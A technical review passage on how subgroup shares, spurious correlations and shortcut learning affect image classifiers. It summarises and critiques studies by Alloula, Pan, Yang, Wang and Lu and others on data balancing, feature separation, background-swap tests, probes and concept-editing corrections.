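The evaluator builds training sets of equal size in which the share of examples with one attribute value rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, then trains a model on each set and scores it on test examples with that value. Each added example with that value replaces one from another group, so the curve of scores measures how much more the group gains from its own examples than from other groups' examples.

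A flat curve means that examples from outside the group are as useful as examples from within it, so more data might still help the group, but it could come from any group. A rising curve means that rarity lowers accuracy. The right-hand end of the curve, where all the training data comes from the group, helps show how much of the problem rarity explains. Suppose scans from a portable machine make up 5% of a training set, and accuracy on them is 75%. If accuracy rises to 90% when all the training scans are portable, rarity explains much of the problem. If it rises only to 77%, the evaluator should consider whether the images are difficult, the labels are wrong, or the whole training set is too small.

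Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on four datasets in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (earlier titled *Representation Invariance and Allocation*). The tasks were telling even from odd digits printed in red or green, detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, telling malignant from benign skin lesions in HAM10000, and recognising toxic comments in CivilComments. For each dataset, they first trained networks on a random sample, then trained them further on 11 equal-sized sets with different shares of one attribute value. They did this nine times for each attribute, with three initial networks and three random splits of the data.

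They summarized each curve by the slope of a straight line, averaged over the attribute's two values. A slope of 0.1 means accuracy on a subgroup, averaged over the two labels, is about ten points higher when that subgroup supplies all the data than when it supplies none. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them, with each attribute's label rates (the share of ill patients, malignant lesions or toxic comments in its two subgroups).

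| Dataset and attribute | Label rates | Accuracy slope, whole network | AUC slope, whole network | Accuracy slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: source of the image | 23%, 13% | 0.129 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| Skin: site of the lesion | 16%, 17% | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Skin: random split | 16%, 17% | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Comments: sexual orientation mentioned | 11%, 26% | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
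| Comments: year | 11%, 11% | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Comments: random split | 11%, 11% | 0.008 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| X-rays: frontal or lateral view | 16%, 26% | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| X-rays: patient's sex | 20%, 25% | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| X-rays: random split | 22%, 23% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

As a control, the random splits divide the examples into two meaningless subgroups, so any slope they show must be due to chance. The slope for the year of a comment (0.013) is hardly larger than the slope for a random split (0.008), while the slopes for the source of a skin image and the site of a lesion are far larger than chance would explain.

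The large slopes appear only when the whole network trains on the new data. When Alloula and colleagues refitted only the last layer, no accuracy slope exceeded 0.02. This is much better evidence that rare attributes hurt performance through the features the network learns than the 1.1-point gain in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is.

The loss changed about twice as fast between 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, as it did over the full range, so the first few examples of a subgroup help the most. Sensitivity was also slightly higher with smaller training sets, as one would expect if the harm comes from having few examples rather than a low percentage.

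### Explanations that failed, and one left untested

Alloula and colleagues measured how the loss changed as a subgroup's share grew. They found no consistent link between this change and whether the subgroup was rare in the initial training, whether the initial network did badly on it, or whether its labels were very unequal. Common beliefs about rare groups imply that more data should help most in these three cases.

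| Property of the subgroup | X-rays | Skin | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the initial training data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Initial accuracy | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

The table gives correlations. For example, patients with a pacemaker, tube or other support device made up only about a fifth of the X-ray data, yet a larger share did not reduce the loss on them. The judgment of inconsistency is correct, but two of the three explanations fit the comments almost perfectly.

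The experiment changed the proportion of ill patients as well as the attribute. About 35% of scans from portable machines show fluid around the lungs, compared with 11% of scans from fixed ones. A training set of portable scans therefore has about three times as many ill patients as a set of fixed scans, and the model's accuracy may change for the same reason it does under class imbalance.

This effect could explain many of the slopes for last-layer training. The steepness of an attribute's loss slope correlates with the difference in label rate between its two subgroups, at 0.81 for the X-rays, 0.79 for the skin lesions and 0.97 for the comments (calculated from the published tables). A last layer refitted on data with more toxic comments will give higher probabilities of toxicity, which changes the loss even if the network is no better at recognising toxic comments. For comments that mention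 sexual orientation, the loss slope was one of the steepest in last-layer training, at −0.026, but the AUC slope was only 0.002.

Rarity still matters in some of these data. The site of a skin lesion has an AUC slope of 0.049 when the whole network is trained, even though lesions at the two kinds of site are malignant about equally often. Anyone who repeats the experiment should keep the label proportions the same in every training set to remove the difficulty.

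### Separation in the features

Alloula and colleagues' explanation is the *latent separation hypothesis*, which holds that a subgroup's share matters if the pretrained network represents the subgroup differently from the rest, but matters little if it represents examples with the same label alike.

In the coloured-digit example, the network does not need colour to tell even digits from odd, and its features for red and green digits were similar. Its features for digits below five and digits from five upwards were about twice as far apart as those for the two colours. Accuracy on each colour hardly depended on its share of the data, but accuracy on the low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. The subgroups were equally common in the initial training, had the same proportion of even digits and started with the same accuracy, so none of the other explanations applies.

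They measure separation by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their theorem concerns two binary classifiers that share the same fixed features, trained on data with different shares of the subgroups and tested on the same distribution. If the distance between the subgroups' features is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, then the accuracies of the classifiers $f'$ and $f''$ on subgroup $a$ satisfy

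$$|\mathrm{Acc}_a(f')-\mathrm{Acc}_a(f'')|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}(f')-\mathrm{Acc}(f'')|.$$

The proof starts with the region of the feature space where $f'$ classifies ill patients correctly. The fraction of ill patients in the subgroup whose features fall in that region differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the fraction among all ill patients. The same holds for healthy patients, so the accuracy of $f'$ on the subgroup is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. This is also true of $f''$, and the two errors add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. If the distance is 0.05 and the overall accuracies are equal, changing the subgroup's share could alter its accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

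The theorem guarantees little sensitivity when there is little separation, but a well-separated subgroup does not always need its own data. In the two-feature Gaussian model, for instance, land and water backgrounds have a total variation distance of 0.84, yet a rare background does no harm because the bird looks the same on both. Rarity does matter for low and high digits, because a 2 and an 8 are both even but have different shapes. The need for subgroup data seems to depend on whether the attribute changes the appearance of the label.

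The measured distances also don't fit the theorem exactly. Estimating the distance between distributions over a thousand features is very hard, so Alloula and colleagues estimated it for each feature separately and took the average. Two subgroups can look alike on every feature and still be easy to tell apart from a combination of features. The true distance can therefore be larger than the average, and the limits they calculate are not guaranteed. Small samples, on the other hand, make the estimated distance too large. On the skin images, even random subgroups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart.

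The distance predicted the loss slopes fairly well. The two correlated significantly in all three real datasets, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when the whole network was trained, whether from its initial weights or from scratch. Image attributes, such as the X-ray view, generally separated the features more than the patient's age, sex or race did.

To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, they added a penalty to the initial training on X-rays. The penalty pulled together the average features of frontal and lateral views with the same label. They then repeated the allocation experiment for five well-separated attributes. The penalty reduced the distance from 0.995 to 0.87, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero.

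They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak for two reasons. First, the penalty lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a network that has learned less about the disease may respond less to any change in its data. Second, the theorem can't explain the result, because at a distance of 0.87 its bound would allow accuracy to change by 100 points. A better control would be a network with equally low accuracy whose features had not been pulled together.

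The most practical test used two large pretrained X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Alloula and colleagues measured the distances, predicted that balancing by view or type of scanner would matter more than balancing by sex or race, and then fitted classifiers on 16,000 images. Balancing by view or scanner raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, even though both models separated men from women more than the smaller X-ray network had. This again suggests that separation alone is not enough for balancing to help.

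### Earlier studies of subgroup shares

The small slope for sex agrees with two earlier studies that Alloula and colleagues cite. Weng and colleagues (2023), using chest X-rays, and Čevora and colleagues (2025), using scans of abdominal organs, found cases in which performance on women stayed level or fell as women's share of the training images rose. Sex may still matter in some datasets, since its slope was 0.058 on the skin lesions. But malignancy was twice as common in one sex as in the other in that dataset, so label proportions may have contributed.

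Rolf and colleagues (2021) had taken a different approach in *Representation Matters*. They trained many models on datasets of different sizes and mixtures, then fitted a formula for the loss on a group $g$:

$$\text{loss}_g=\frac{A_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}}+\frac{B_g^2}{n^{\,q}}+C_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total number. Rolf and colleagues estimate the other quantities separately for each group. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, the second shrinks with data from any group, and $C_g$ is the loss that remains however much data is added. More examples of the group therefore help when the first term is large, more examples of any kind help when the second is large, and better labels or images help when $C_g$ is large.

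The formula is hard to use when a group's share has little effect. When Alloula and colleagues fitted it to their X-ray results for men and women, one estimate of $A_g$ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647. They suggest it worked better for Rolf and colleagues because all the groups in that study gained from a larger share. Both teams agree that the best mixture depends on the dataset and need not be balanced.

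### Choosing which groups to enlarge

Pan and colleagues varied the label and the attribute together, training a network on 343 mixtures of the four groups for each of four datasets and comparing the average of the four group accuracies. On their rebuilt Waterbirds, the balanced mixture scored 95.3%, while the best tenth of the mixtures scored between 95.9% and 96.6%. When they repeated the best mixtures with three random seeds, the scores were between 95.4% and 96.5%. The highest of 343 scores will exceed the balanced score partly by chance, so these results are stronger evidence that many mixtures do as well as the balanced one than that some do better.

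Their Gaussian model explains why so many mixtures perform equally well. A mixture is exactly as good as the balanced one whenever the classes are equal in size and the attribute is equally common in both, no matter how rare the attribute is. Mixtures close to these are nearly as good.

Pan and colleagues also derive a way to choose which data to add. They use four group accuracies to estimate how easy the label and the attribute are to read, then calculate which small change in the mixture would raise the average group accuracy fastest. They compare adding examples in this direction with adding the same number to move straight towards balance, from three starting mixtures on each of the four datasets.

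After 15 of the 25 steps, the calculated direction had the higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons. The advantage ranged from 1.4 to 12.2 points and averaged 6.5. Seven of the 12 differences in average group accuracy were statistically significant, with three seeds each. Pan and colleagues chose the starting mixtures because the model predicted a large difference for them, so the difference would probably be smaller on a typical dataset. The curves also tend to converge by the end, so the method saves data more than it improves the final result.

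In all three starting mixtures, one label made up less than 14% of the data, so the gains may come largely from correcting the class imbalance sooner. A resampling experiment began with 9,000 bird images and discarded some to reach either a balanced mixture or one found by following the calculated direction.

| Training data | Rare label, common attribute | Rare label, rare attribute | Common label, common attribute | Common label, rare attribute |
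|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 |
| Balanced by discarding | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Calculated mixture | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 |

The calculated mixture has almost equal classes, with 218 and 236 images. The rare attribute makes up 13% of one class and 11% of the other, instead of the original 2% and 18%. The method removes nearly all of the class imbalance and the correlation, but the attribute remains rare. It keeps 454 images, compared with 112 for full balancing.

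Worst-group accuracy was 84.8% with the calculated mixture and 83.7% with the balanced one. (Pan and colleagues also report an average group accuracy of 77.7% for the balanced mixture. Either that figure or the 83.7% must be wrong, because the average across groups can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy.) The difference between the mixtures was larger when Pan and colleagues repeated images instead of discarding them. The balanced mixture then used each of the 28 images in the smallest group about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy was 36.6%. The calculated mixture used each about 31 times and reached 54.1%.

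Pan and colleagues also compared their method with an adaptation of Rolf and colleagues' approach, which enlarges each group in turn by 10% of the current data, trains a model each time and moves in the direction that helped most. From one starting mixture on the rebuilt Waterbirds, the adapted approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, against 84.2% for the calculated direction and 79.7% for moving towards balance. It needs five training runs for every estimate of the direction, while Pan and colleagues' method needs none after the first model.

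### Where the two accounts conflict

Both papers reject the idea that groups of equal size are always best, but they differ on attributes that are easy to detect. According to Alloula and colleagues, balance is most likely to matter for these attributes. In Pan and colleagues' model, an easily detected attribute does no harm if it is unrelated to the label, however rare some of its values are.

The conflict comes from Pan and colleagues' assumption that the core feature is the same across backgrounds. They assume a waterbird looks the same on land and on water, so a classifier can learn to recognise it on either. This assumption is false for some of Alloula and colleagues' data, such as low and high digits, and probably frontal and lateral X-rays. A frontal view can't fully replace a lateral one, because the same disease looks different from the side.

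An evaluator can check the assumption by training two models, one only on examples without the rare attribute value and the other only on examples with it. The two training sets have the same size and label proportions, so both will have to be small if few examples have the value. If the models do about equally well on test examples with the value, Pan and colleagues' advice is safe to follow, and the money is better spent on rare labels or on groups that contradict a correlation. If the first model does clearly worse, the model needs training examples with the rare value.

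Alloula and colleagues warn that an exact recommendation, such as 35% women and 65% men, would probably be unreliable because of confounding and noise, whereas Pan and colleagues' method produces one at every step. With 10% changes to their estimates of how easy the features are to read, Pan and colleagues found that the method still mostly beat moving towards balance, but they tested this from only one starting mixture.

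### When there is nothing to reweight

A group that never occurs in training is a different problem from a group that is merely rare. Let $n_g$ be the number of training examples in group $g$, $\bar\ell_g(\theta)$ the average loss on them and $w_g$ their weight. The weighted training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g w_g\,n_g\,\bar\ell_g(\theta).$$

If $n_g$ is zero, the group adds nothing to the sum, whatever its weight. There are no images to resample, and GroupDRO can't respond to a high loss on the group because it has no examples to compute that loss from. Two classifiers that agree on all the training groups have the same weighted loss even if one of them fails completely on the missing group.

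Missing only one combination of label and attribute is very different from missing the attribute value altogether. A set of bird photographs with these backgrounds illustrates the difference.

| Background | Landbirds in training | Waterbirds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Water | yes | yes |
| Land | yes | no |
| Snow | no | no |

Snow never appears in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may be unpredictable, but the data don't link it to either label. Land appears only with landbirds, so it predicts that label perfectly in training. A waterbird on land is therefore a new combination in which the background strongly indicates the wrong label.

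In the Gaussian model with unlimited data, if a background is absent from the training images, accuracy on it is 92.1%, the same as for balanced data. But if only waterbirds on land are missing, with equal classes and half of the landbirds on each background, accuracy on that group is 79.6%.

If the training data has no waterbirds on land, reweighting can still help by giving the landbirds on land a weight of zero. All the remaining birds are then on water, so the background no longer predicts the label, and land becomes an unseen value. In the model, this restores accuracy to 92.1%, but a real network may do worse. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on birds against plain grey and another on data with the correlation, and the first did only slightly better on the ordinary backgrounds. Collecting even a few waterbirds on land would probably be more useful, since the first examples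 of a group tend to help most.

### How benchmarks construct unseen groups

The three datasets that Yang and colleagues use for unseen attributes test different things. Living17 comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2020), which introduced a way to build such tests from existing datasets. ImageNet's categories form a hierarchy in which a broad class such as "bear" contains several narrower ones. The benchmark uses some of the narrower categories for training and others for testing, so a network might learn "bear" from two species and then have to recognise two others. Santurkar and colleagues also measured how well people do on these tasks to make sure that the new subtypes are recognisable, because otherwise a failure on an unseen group could mean that the task is impossible.

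In Living17, the core feature itself changes, because a new species of bear differs physically from the familiar ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute is hard to define there. Living17 is a sound test of whether a network recognizes new members of a class, but a network could fail it without relying on any irrelevant attribute.

For ImageNetBG, networks train on ordinary photographs from nine broad classes, and the 4,050 test images put the objects on backgrounds from other photographs. The individual backgrounds are new, and Yang and colleagues describe them as unseen, but most are of types that appear in training. For example, a dog may appear in front of water like that behind the fish in training. The dataset is therefore closer to a test of missing combinations of class and background, and the backgrounds will mislead a network that relies on them.

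Yang and colleagues deliberately left the rarest combinations of object and context out of the NICO++ training set, so the dataset tests performance on missing combinations. These combinations also have the fewest test examples. A missing combination is weaker evidence against a label in NICO++ than in a two-class dataset, because each context appears with many other objects.

None of the three separately tests the simplest case, a completely new value of an irrelevant attribute, such as the first birds in snow. Alloula and colleagues come closer when they leave a subgroup out of later training entirely. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was about the same whether the later training included only such patients or none, while accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower if it included none from that source. However, the initial training had already included every subgroup.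 Accuracy also dropped more for well-separated subgroups in runs that avoided this problem by training from scratch without the subgroup.

### What larger pretraining sets changed

Pretraining on more varied images might help with unseen groups because the network would already have been trained on similar attributes. Yang and colleagues concluded that larger and more varied pretraining sets raise worst-group accuracy, but they compared pretraining sets on only one dataset with unseen groups, NICO++. The table shows results for ordinary training without attribute labels.

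| Network | Pretraining data | Method | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million images | labels | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, 14 million | labels | 40.0% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million | labels | 33.3% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-21K, 14 million | labels | 50.0% |
| Vision transformer | SWAG, 3.6 billion | hashtags | 50.0% |
| Vision transformer | OpenAI's collection, 400 million | captions | 33.3% |
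| Vision transformer | LAION-2B, 2.3 billion | captions | 30.0% |

Pretraining on more images did not reliably help. The transformer pretrained on 2.3 billion captioned images scored 20 points below the one pretrained on 14 million labelled images, though the pretraining methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The scores are also coarse because the worst group is so small. If it has six images, one more correct prediction raises accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0%. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K scored either 33.3% or 20.0% after ordinary training, depending on whether Yang and colleagues used attribute labels to choose the final model.

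The prototype ensemble's score of 50.0% has the same weakness. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* reports that an ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers scored zero on NICO++, but the difference might come from a few photographs. The gains on Living17 are based on more images, although the method was more sensitive to its settings there than on the other datasets tested.

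NICO++ would be more informative if researchers also reported the average accuracy over all the missing combinations. They could then randomly choose some combinations that have many images, remove them from the training set, and test on several hundred images of each. A second run that removes a whole context but keeps the same number of training images would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the new context and how much from its association with the other labels.

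## Testing whether the model still uses the attribute

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) does not measure how much a model relies on an attribute, because it compares different images and reports only one group's accuracy. The most direct test is to change the attribute and check whether the model's predictions change. If that is impossible, an evaluator can vary the correlation in the training data, or how strongly the network encodes the attribute, and check whether the gaps between groups change too. Looking for the attribute in the network's features is the weakest test, because a network can encode an attribute without using it.

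### Changing only the attribute

Waterbirds suits this test because its images are composites. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair each image $x$ with a copy $x'$ that has the same bird on the opposite kind of background. If $F$ is the bird, $A$ the mask that marks its pixels, and $B$ and $B'$ the two backgrounds, then

$$x=A\odot F+(1-A)\odot B,\qquad x'=A\odot F+(1-A)\odot B',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The bird keeps its appearance, size and position, and the choice of the new background does not depend on the kind of bird. The evaluator runs the classifier on both images and counts how often the prediction changes, separately for each group and in each direction. If the classifier uses the background as a shortcut, moving birds from land to water will mostly turn "landbird" into "waterbird".

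Some predictions will change merely because the new picture is different. A sham swap, which replaces one land background with another, measures how many change for this reason. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the classifier relies on the difference between land and water.

The two-feature Gaussian model gives an idea of what to expect. The table uses the earlier example, where 90% of the birds are landbirds and 90% of each kind are on the matching background. The last two columns are original calculations and assume that a swap moves the background feature by the average difference between land and water.

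| Training data | WGA | Predictions changed by a swap | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.3% | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| Classes balanced | 78.7% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| Correlation removed | 73.8% | 0% | 0 |
| All four groups balanced | 92.1% | 0% | 0 |

Class balancing raises WGA, but swapping the background still changes almost as many predictions as before. That number falls slightly even though the classifier's weight on the background rises, because a swap changes only predictions that were close enough to the decision boundary. Evaluators should therefore also record how much the score changes. Wang and Lu do this by measuring the drop in the network's score for the class it originally predicted.

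A swap can mislead if the edit changes more than the attribute. Wang and Lu require that pixels outside the edited region change by no more than 1/255 of the brightness range on average. They also inspect 100 pairs for each dataset and editing method, and revise the method if more than 5% are faulty. These checks are harder to pass with CelebA because changing a person's apparent sex requires an image generator, which may also alter the hair, and hair colour is the core feature.

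Wang and Lu keep only pairs in which the swap lowers the score by at least 0.5, because they want to study how an existing influence travels through the network. To measure how common reliance on the attribute is, an evaluator has to count every pair, including those in which the swap doesn't change the score.

Disturbing the whole image cannot replace swapping the background as a test. When Kumar blurred whole images, predictions changed far more often in the conflicting groups than in the aligned ones. Kumar's explanation is that the network had memorized the images in the conflicting groups individually, which made their predictions fragile, while the shared shortcut remained usable after the blur. A prediction that stays the same after a blur may therefore still depend on the background, but one that stays the same after a background swap probably does not.

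The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* contains an unusually complete version of the test. Each image in its artificial dataset, Squares, shows a small red square. The label is whether the square is bright or dark, and the background's brightness is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 98% of the training images. Because only these two brightnesses matter, the study could generate images for a grid of combinations and plot the classifier's prediction for each. A classifier that ignores the background has a vertical decision boundary when the square's brightness is on the horizontal axis.

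After ordinary training (ERM), the decision boundary was nearly horizontal, so the network used almost nothing but the background, and its WGA was 1.8%. GroupDRO raised WGA to 50.3%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The average over the four groups was only 61.3%, so accuracy on the two aligned groups, which had been nearly perfect under ERM, can have averaged at most 72.3%. The new boundary was irregular. GroupDRO had made the network rely less on the background, but the network still could not classify the square reliably.

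### Changing the correlation in training

When nobody can edit the attribute convincingly, an evaluator can build several training sets that differ only in the correlation. Let one label make up a share $c$ of the data and one attribute value a share $s$. If both shares are fixed, a single number $\delta$ determines the shares of all four groups:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{11}&=cs+\delta, & r_{10}&=c(1-s)-\delta,\\
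r_{01}&=(1-c)s-\delta, & r_{00}&=(1-c)(1-s)+\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The evaluator trains models at several values of $\delta$, with several random seeds for each value, and tests them all on the same images. If the correlation causes the gap between groups, the alignment contrast should be close to zero at $\delta=0$ and grow with $\delta$. It should also change sign when $\delta$ is negative. For example, a network that mostly saw waterbirds on land during training should recognise them better on land than on water. This reversal is worth testing because a group with difficult images or wrong labels will probably remain weak whether $\delta$ is positive or negative.

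A growing gap can still have another cause. Raising $\delta$ makes the conflicting groups smaller, so the network may do worse on them only because it has fewer examples. There is a simple remedy if both labels and both attribute values are equally common. The evaluator keeps 100 images in each conflicting group and increases each aligned group from 100 to 1,900. The labels and attribute values remain equally common, no conflicting image disappears, and the aligned share rises from 50% to 95%. If accuracy on the conflicting groups falls even so, a shortage of examples cannot be the reason. (Every model should make the same number of passes through its data, so that each conflicting image appears equally often.)

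This test is weaker than a swap because it examines a training procedure. It can show that the procedure learns a shortcut from correlated data, but the model a hospital intends to use may have been trained on different data or with different settings.

The reproducibility study has two versions of four of its five datasets, and comparing them might provide a test of this kind. In the symmetric version, the attribute agrees with the label in 98% of the examples in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the attribute values and the other is split 98 to 2. The table gives the group shares in percent for these versions and for two more that would help to interpret the comparison.

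| Training set | Class A, value 0 | Class A, value 1 | Class B, value 0 | Class B, value 1 | Rarer attribute value | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 49 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 50% | 2,401 |
| Asymmetric | 25 | 25 | 49 | 1 | 26% | 49 |
| Weaker symmetric (proposed) | 43.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 43.75 | 50% | 49 |
| Uncorrelated (proposed) | 37 | 13 | 37 | 13 | 26% | 1 |

The two existing versions do not separate correlation from attribute imbalance. Compared with the symmetric version, the asymmetric version has a much weaker association, a rare attribute value, and one tiny group instead of two. Uncorrected networks had an average group accuracy 3.5 to 20.1 points higher on the asymmetric version across all four datasets, but any of the three changes could be responsible.

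Comparing the asymmetric set with the weaker symmetric set, which has the same odds ratio, would show the effect of the attribute's rarity. Comparing it with the uncorrelated set, which has the same attribute proportions, would show the effect of the correlation. Neither comparison would be perfect, because the smallest group has eight of the 800 training images in the asymmetric set, but 50 in the weaker symmetric set and 104 in the uncorrelated set.

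The study does exclude class imbalance, since both classes have the same size in each version. Any gain from a correction there cannot come from balancing the classes. Hackstein and Bender's Camelyon17 experiment instead keeps the attribute's frequency within each class fixed and changes the class ratio, which also changes the attribute's overall share. With 30 examples of the common class for every one of the rare class, the hospital that supplies half of the images in the balanced set supplies only 12.6%.

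### Changing how strongly the network encodes the attribute

Medical data often allow neither of these tests. No one can change a patient's age in an X-ray without changing anything else, and a hospital may have too few patients to build several training sets. Brown and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*.

Brown and colleagues train a series of networks, each with shared layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the attribute, age. During training, the error on age also changes the shared layers, and a scaling factor controls how strongly. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode more about age, while a negative factor pushes them to discard it. The factor varies across the series. For each network, they measure how well a new predictor can read age from the frozen features, and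 how much disease prediction performance differs across patient groups. If the differences are larger in networks that encode more about age, a shortcut is a likely cause.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to radiology and dermatology and found cases in which shortcut learning was not responsible for the unfairness. Removing information about the attribute would be the wrong fix there. The evaluator should instead look at causes such as rare patient groups, difficult cases or inconsistent diagnoses.

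However, a link between how strongly a network encodes age and the size of the group gap can appear without a shortcut, because forcing the network to discard age may also damage features it needs to recognise the disease. Alloula and colleagues saw a similar side effect when their penalty on differences between X-ray views lowered overall accuracy by almost six points. An evaluator should therefore plot overall accuracy beside the group gap and compare networks that are about equally accurate. A shortcut can also exist without a link. If age remains easy to read from the network at every setting, the disease output can use it throughout, and the gap may hardly change.

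### Finding the attribute in the features

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that tries to predict the attribute from a trained network's frozen features. It takes little compute to train and requires only attribute labels. As in the audit by Drenkow and colleagues, the probe should train on examples from one class at a time, or on data in which the attribute and label are unrelated.

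A successful probe shows that the information is available to the classifier, but the classifier may still ignore it. In the Gaussian model, a probe identifies the background correctly 92.1% of the time whether the classifier's weight on the background is large or zero. Similarly, last-layer retraining (DFR) leaves the features unchanged, so a probe of those features gives the same result before and after retraining, even if the new last layer no longer uses the background.

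A linear probe's failure to detect the attribute is also inconclusive. The probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, and later layers may still be able to use that information. Wang and Lu point out that making an attribute almost unreadable to a linear probe may not remove its effect on the prediction.

Refitting the last layer can also probe for the core feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) refits the last layer of networks from both ordinary and group-robust training, using data without the correlation. After refitting, the features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group-robust training. If group-robust training had produced better features for recognizing birds, its advantage should have survived the refitting, so much of its gain must lie in how the last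 layer weighs the features.

The choice of architecture and pretraining strongly affected the quality of the features. By choosing these well and then refitting the last layer, Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Even so, if another team later fits a new last layer to correlated data, the model can start relying on the spurious attribute again.

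### Replacing features inside the network

A stronger test than a probe is to change the features and observe the prediction. Wang and Lu run a network on an image and on its background-swapped copy. At a chosen layer, they overwrite the original image's features at the positions of the background with the features from the copy, and then let the remaining layers finish. They compare the effect with that of swapping the background in the image itself:

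$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x')}.$$

Here $z_c$ is the score for the class the network originally predicted, and $z_c^{(l)}$ is that score after the replacement at layer $l$. A value near 1 means the background's influence still depends on the features at those positions, while a value near 0 means replacing those features no longer undoes that influence.

In 86% to 93% of the pairs, $W_l$ dropped to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three layers. The median drop came 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Replacing a larger region delayed the drop but did not prevent it, and replacing random regions did not produce the same pattern.

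The removal described in the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, happens midway through the computation, after earlier layers have processed the background and spread its influence to other positions. The network's input still contains the background, which the subtitle makes easy to miss. The main lesson of the experiment is that editing one part of a late layer may not remove an attribute's effect.

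Wang and Lu also compare corrections by WGA and by a *cue residual*. The residual is the distance between the corrected prediction and the network's prediction for the swapped image, divided by the same distance before correction. A residual of 1 means the correction brought the two predictions no closer, and 0 means they match. The values below are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

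| Method | Waterbirds WGA | Waterbirds residual | UrbanCars WGA | UrbanCars residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Editing the input image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO removes 63% of the errors in the worst group but only 28% of the residual. DFR has a lower WGA than GroupDRO on both datasets and a slightly lower residual. Editing the image leaves by far the smallest residual of the four methods, but its WGA is lower than GroupDRO's or DFR's. Taken at face value, these results show that WGA and reliance can rank corrections differently.

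The residual is a doubtful measure, though. By definition, it should be exactly 1 for ERM, which has had no correction, and 0 for image editing if the edited image is also the reference. Wang and Lu do not explain which prediction serves as the reference for GroupDRO or DFR. The average accuracies are also doubtful. Given the other accuracies reported for each method, weighting the Waterbirds groups by either their training or their test proportions cannot produce both the 96.8% for ERM and the 94.1% for image editing.

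The reference is also a problem because it has the opposite background rather than no background. For a waterbird on land, it is the network's prediction for the same bird on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Wang and Lu's own correction trains a module to reproduce such predictions and reaches a WGA of 93.8% with a residual of 0.14, but some of that gain could come from the shortcut itself. The share of predictions that change after a background swap would have been easier to interpret, if reported for every corrected model.

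### Corrections that edit a concept

Some corrections act on the attribute itself, using a direction in the features much like the one a probe finds. The reproducibility study computes a vector $v$ from the average features of examples without the attribute to the average features of examples with it, or takes the direction from a linear classifier. It uses examples from only one class so that the vector does not also capture the label. Two of the methods it compares use the vector as follows.

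P-ClArC removes the attribute by giving all images the same value along $v$. If $a$ stands for the features of an image, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average of the features without the attribute, the new features are

$$h(a)=a-vv^\top a+vv^\top z.$$

RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and penalizes the network for responding to them. It adds to the training loss the term

$$\lambda\left(\nabla_a\left[m\cdot f(a)\right]\cdot v\right)^2,$$

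where $f(a)$ contains the class scores, $m$ weights the classes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the scores change as the features move along $v$, so it is a measure of reliance in its own right. But it can be zero even though the network uses the attribute, if $v$ misses the direction that matters.

The study also tests counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Hackstein and Bender applied to rare classes. In CFKD, a teacher labels generated images that flip the network's prediction. The *feedback accuracy* is the share of these images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A low value means that the network often responds to something irrelevant, so CFKD can test for reliance on attributes that nobody has named.

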